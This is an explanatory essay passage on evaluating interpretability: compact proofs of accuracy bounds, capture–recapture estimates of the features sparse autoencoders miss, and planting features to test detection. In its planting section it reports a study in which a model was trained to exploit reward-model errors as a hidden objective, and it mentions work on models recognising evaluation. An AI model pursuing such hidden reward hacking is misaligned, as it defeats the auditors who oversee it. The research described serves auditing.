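Most ablations replace the unexplained parts of a network with zeros or averages. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that those parts take whatever values would do the most harm. If the network must still give the right answer under that assumption, the unexplained parts cannot change it.

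In Wu and colleagues' version, a program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each input, it calculates this network's lead, which is the correct answer's score minus the highest wrong answer's score, and an upper limit on how much smaller the real network's lead could be. If the lead is 5 and the limit is 3, the real network must be right. If the limit is 6, the program counts the input as wrong, although the real network may well get it right. The fraction of inputs that pass is a guaranteed lower bound on the real network's accuracy, even if the explanation is false. However, a false explanation can make the bound too low.

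Running the network on every possible input would give its exact accuracy even if we had no explanation of how it works. A proof of its accuracy is therefore evidence of understanding only if it takes less computation than this, which is why Gross and colleagues call such proofs compact. *Evaluating Explanations* describes the method as a way to grade an explanation for both accuracy and simplicity.

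Gross and colleagues tested the idea on 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Each transformer's single attention head gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, and copies the numbers in proportion to their weights, so the transformer usually outputs the largest.

Because attention computes a weighted average, one proof needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the transformer is right on all such simplified versions of a sequence, it is also right on the sequence itself. Shorter proofs also use the finding that the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size. They group the numbers well below the largest and use the worst case in that group.

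| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy, average | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| run every input | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
| check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| also group the smaller numbers | 70.2% | about 2 million |
| the same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 34.9% | about 2 million |

The last two rows show that a low accuracy guarantee may reflect a crude proof instead of a poor explanation. Both proofs use about the same amount of computation on the same transformers, but the cruder one guarantees only half as much accuracy.

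The most serious obstacle is that small unexplained errors add up. In transformers with one attention layer and no MLP layers, Gross and colleagues tried to replace each of the matrices behind the attention weights with a simple approximation. The combined error was small in practice, but they could not explain why the separate errors did not reinforce one another, so they had to assume in the proof that the errors did. The resulting limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. The problem could be much worse in a language model with dozens of layers.

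### What the proofs found in group networks

Wu and colleagues applied the method to networks trained on S₅ and found structure missing from both the irrep and coset explanations.

In the standard irrep of S₅, there are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each object. The matrix of a reordering moves these vectors onto one another in the same way as the reordering moves the objects. A complete circuit has at least one neuron for each ordered pair of these vectors, b and b′, so it needs at least 25 neurons. Up to scaling, the weights of the neuron for b and b′ are

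first input weight for x: bᵀρ(x)a

second input weight for y: −aᵀρ(y)b′

output weight for z: −bᵀρ(z)b′

The vector a is the same for all 25 pairs. Apart from the signs, this is the pattern in the theorem by He and colleagues, with u and w limited to the five vectors and v held fixed.

This explains the earlier observations that each neuron uses one irrep and that its input weights are constant on cosets. The weights are constant because many reorderings leave a given vector in place. It also suggests why networks learn the standard irrep more often than its product with the sign irrep, although both have four dimensions. The smallest set of vectors that the product irrep moves among themselves has ten members, so a complete circuit needs at least 100 neurons, most of the 128 in Chughtai and colleagues' networks. How often networks learned each irrep of S₅ follows the size of its smallest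 such set, not its dimension.

Wu and colleagues then trained 100 networks and calculated three lower bounds on each network's accuracy. Running every input took 2.20 seconds and gave an average bound of 100%. The bound from the new explanation took 0.75 seconds and was at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but it averaged 50.4% across all 100. The bound from the coset explanation was 0% for every network.

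The guarantee averaged 50.4% across all 100 networks, but 91.7% across the 55 that fitted the new explanation on inspection, so it averaged close to zero for the other 45. Some of those 45 did not use the same vector a throughout, and others had no neurons for some of the pairs. Yet in all 100 networks, each neuron used one irrep and had weights that were constant on cosets, so an analyst who checked only these two properties would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

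The coset explanation could still be true despite its 0%. It identifies when the sum of a neuron's inputs should be close to zero, but not how large the sum should be otherwise, and it leaves much of the output weights and the bias unspecified. The proof therefore has to assume the worst about all of these. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

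A high bound is the strongest positive evidence these tests provide. It doesn't require a list of every type or copy, because accuracy can't fall below the bound no matter what the analyst has overlooked. But S₅ has 14,400 possible questions, so a guarantee of 95% still allows up to 720 errors. The method also needs a precise definition of the behaviour, which exists for "gives the correct product" but not for "never manipulates anyone".

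### Estimating what two searches missed

Ecologists have long had to estimate how many animals or species they have not seen. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that people easily mistake unseen types for nonexistent ones because the list of what they have observed looks complete. One way to estimate how many were missed is to search twice and measure how much the results overlap. According to *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018), researchers have also used this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of faults in a large piece of software.

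Suppose that two independent searches of a language model find 1,000 features each, and 300 are the same. If all features are equally easy to find, the second search should find the same fraction of the first search's features as of the whole population:

300/1,000 = 1,000/N, so N = 1,000 · 1,000/300 ≈ 3,333.

Together, the searches found 1,700 different features, about half of the estimated total. The standard error from chance alone is only about 135, so the estimate looks precise. However, very different populations could produce the same result:

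| What the searches found | True number of features |
|---|---|
| only real features, all equally easy to find | 3,333 |
| 200 spurious latents in each search, with no matches between them | 2,133 |
| the same 100 spurious latents in both searches | 4,050 |
| 1,111 easy features, each with a 50% chance of detection per search, and 8,889 hard ones with a 5% chance | 10,000 |

Spurious latents can bias the estimate in either direction, depending on whether they match. Features that are hard for both searches bias it downwards. If feature i has probability pᵢ of being found in each search, the method estimates approximately

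(Σ pᵢ)² / Σ pᵢ²,

which equals the number of features only if all the probabilities are the same. This is the participation ratio again, so rare or elusive features barely affect it. A feature that neither search could ever find doesn't affect it at all.

Paulo and Belrose's sparse autoencoders show the bias. Two of their dictionaries for Pythia-160M overlap by 42%, which would give a capture–recapture estimate of about 78,000 latents in total. But their nine dictionaries together contain at least about 125,000, so the estimate is too low even for the latents this method can find. The estimate also depends on the settings, because the overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose allowed more latents to be active at once, even though the model and its number of features stayed the same.

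With more than two searches, the features that appeared in only one of them help estimate how many new features another search would find. *The Statistical Compass* traces this idea to work on animal species by Fisher, Corbet and Williams and to Good's later work on frequencies. Efron and Thisted applied it to the words that Shakespeare knew but never used in his surviving writings. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) extends it to observations that each show several features at once. The estimated number of new features in the next observation is the number of features seen exactly once divided by the number of observations.

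About 103,000 latents appeared in only one of the nine dictionaries. If we treat each dictionary as one observation, this count implies that a tenth should add about 11,500 new latents, more than a third of its total. This is good evidence that the search is unfinished, but it doesn't show how many latents remain to be found, or how many of them correspond to features that Pythia uses.

### Planting features and counting how many are found

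To measure how well a search works, researchers can plant something in a model and ask analysts who don't know what it is to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found this hidden objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not find it.

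This experiment tests whether analysts can find a cause of concern, which is closer to the goal of a safety audit than reconstructing activations is. But one planted objective isn't enough to estimate what fraction of a model's hidden objectives the teams would find. The successful teams also had several methods available, so we can't conclude that any one of them would have been enough.

Planting many features in a network would let analysts estimate what fraction of features they detect. If they find 15 of 20 planted features, the rate is about 75%, and if they also find 300 natural features, we might estimate that the network has 400 natural features in total. This is capture–recapture, with the planted features as the tagged animals. Unlike a second search, planting guarantees that the tagged features are real.

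High detection rates are difficult to establish. Even if analysts find all 20 planted features, a true rate of 86% would produce this result about 5% of the time. To rule out a rate below 99% with the same confidence, they would have to find all 299 of 299 planted features. Even this might not be enough for enumerative safety, since missing 1% of a million features would leave 10,000 unfound.

The planted features also have to resemble the natural ones. Researchers usually plant behaviours through brief extra training, which may leave clearer traces than gradual learning during the main training does. They also tend to plant things they can describe, and a natural feature may have no simple description. Synthetic tests of sparse autoencoders have the same limitation. Failing to find planted features is therefore more informative than finding them, especially if they were meant to be easy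 to find.

### When a partial list is enough

If analysts find a feature that makes a model insert vulnerabilities into code, they have found a problem even if they missed many other features. They need a complete search only if they want to conclude that no such feature exists.

Some researchers have changed their goals accordingly. Nanda's team moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to working on safety problems where it can measure progress (*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, 2025). He cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being evaluated, in which simple activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations, was more effective than complex methods. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he also recommends probes and argues for a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. Barez and colleagues see interpretability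 as one layer of defence that does not guarantee safety on its own.

Relying on a portfolio of methods gives up the claim about every possible input that made enumerative safety attractive. A portfolio is more useful when its methods fail in different cases. Two detectors that each miss 10% of harmful behaviour would together miss only 1% if their failures were independent, but the full 10% if both missed the same cases. Researchers can measure this overlap on behaviours they already know about, but it may differ for behaviours they have not yet discovered.
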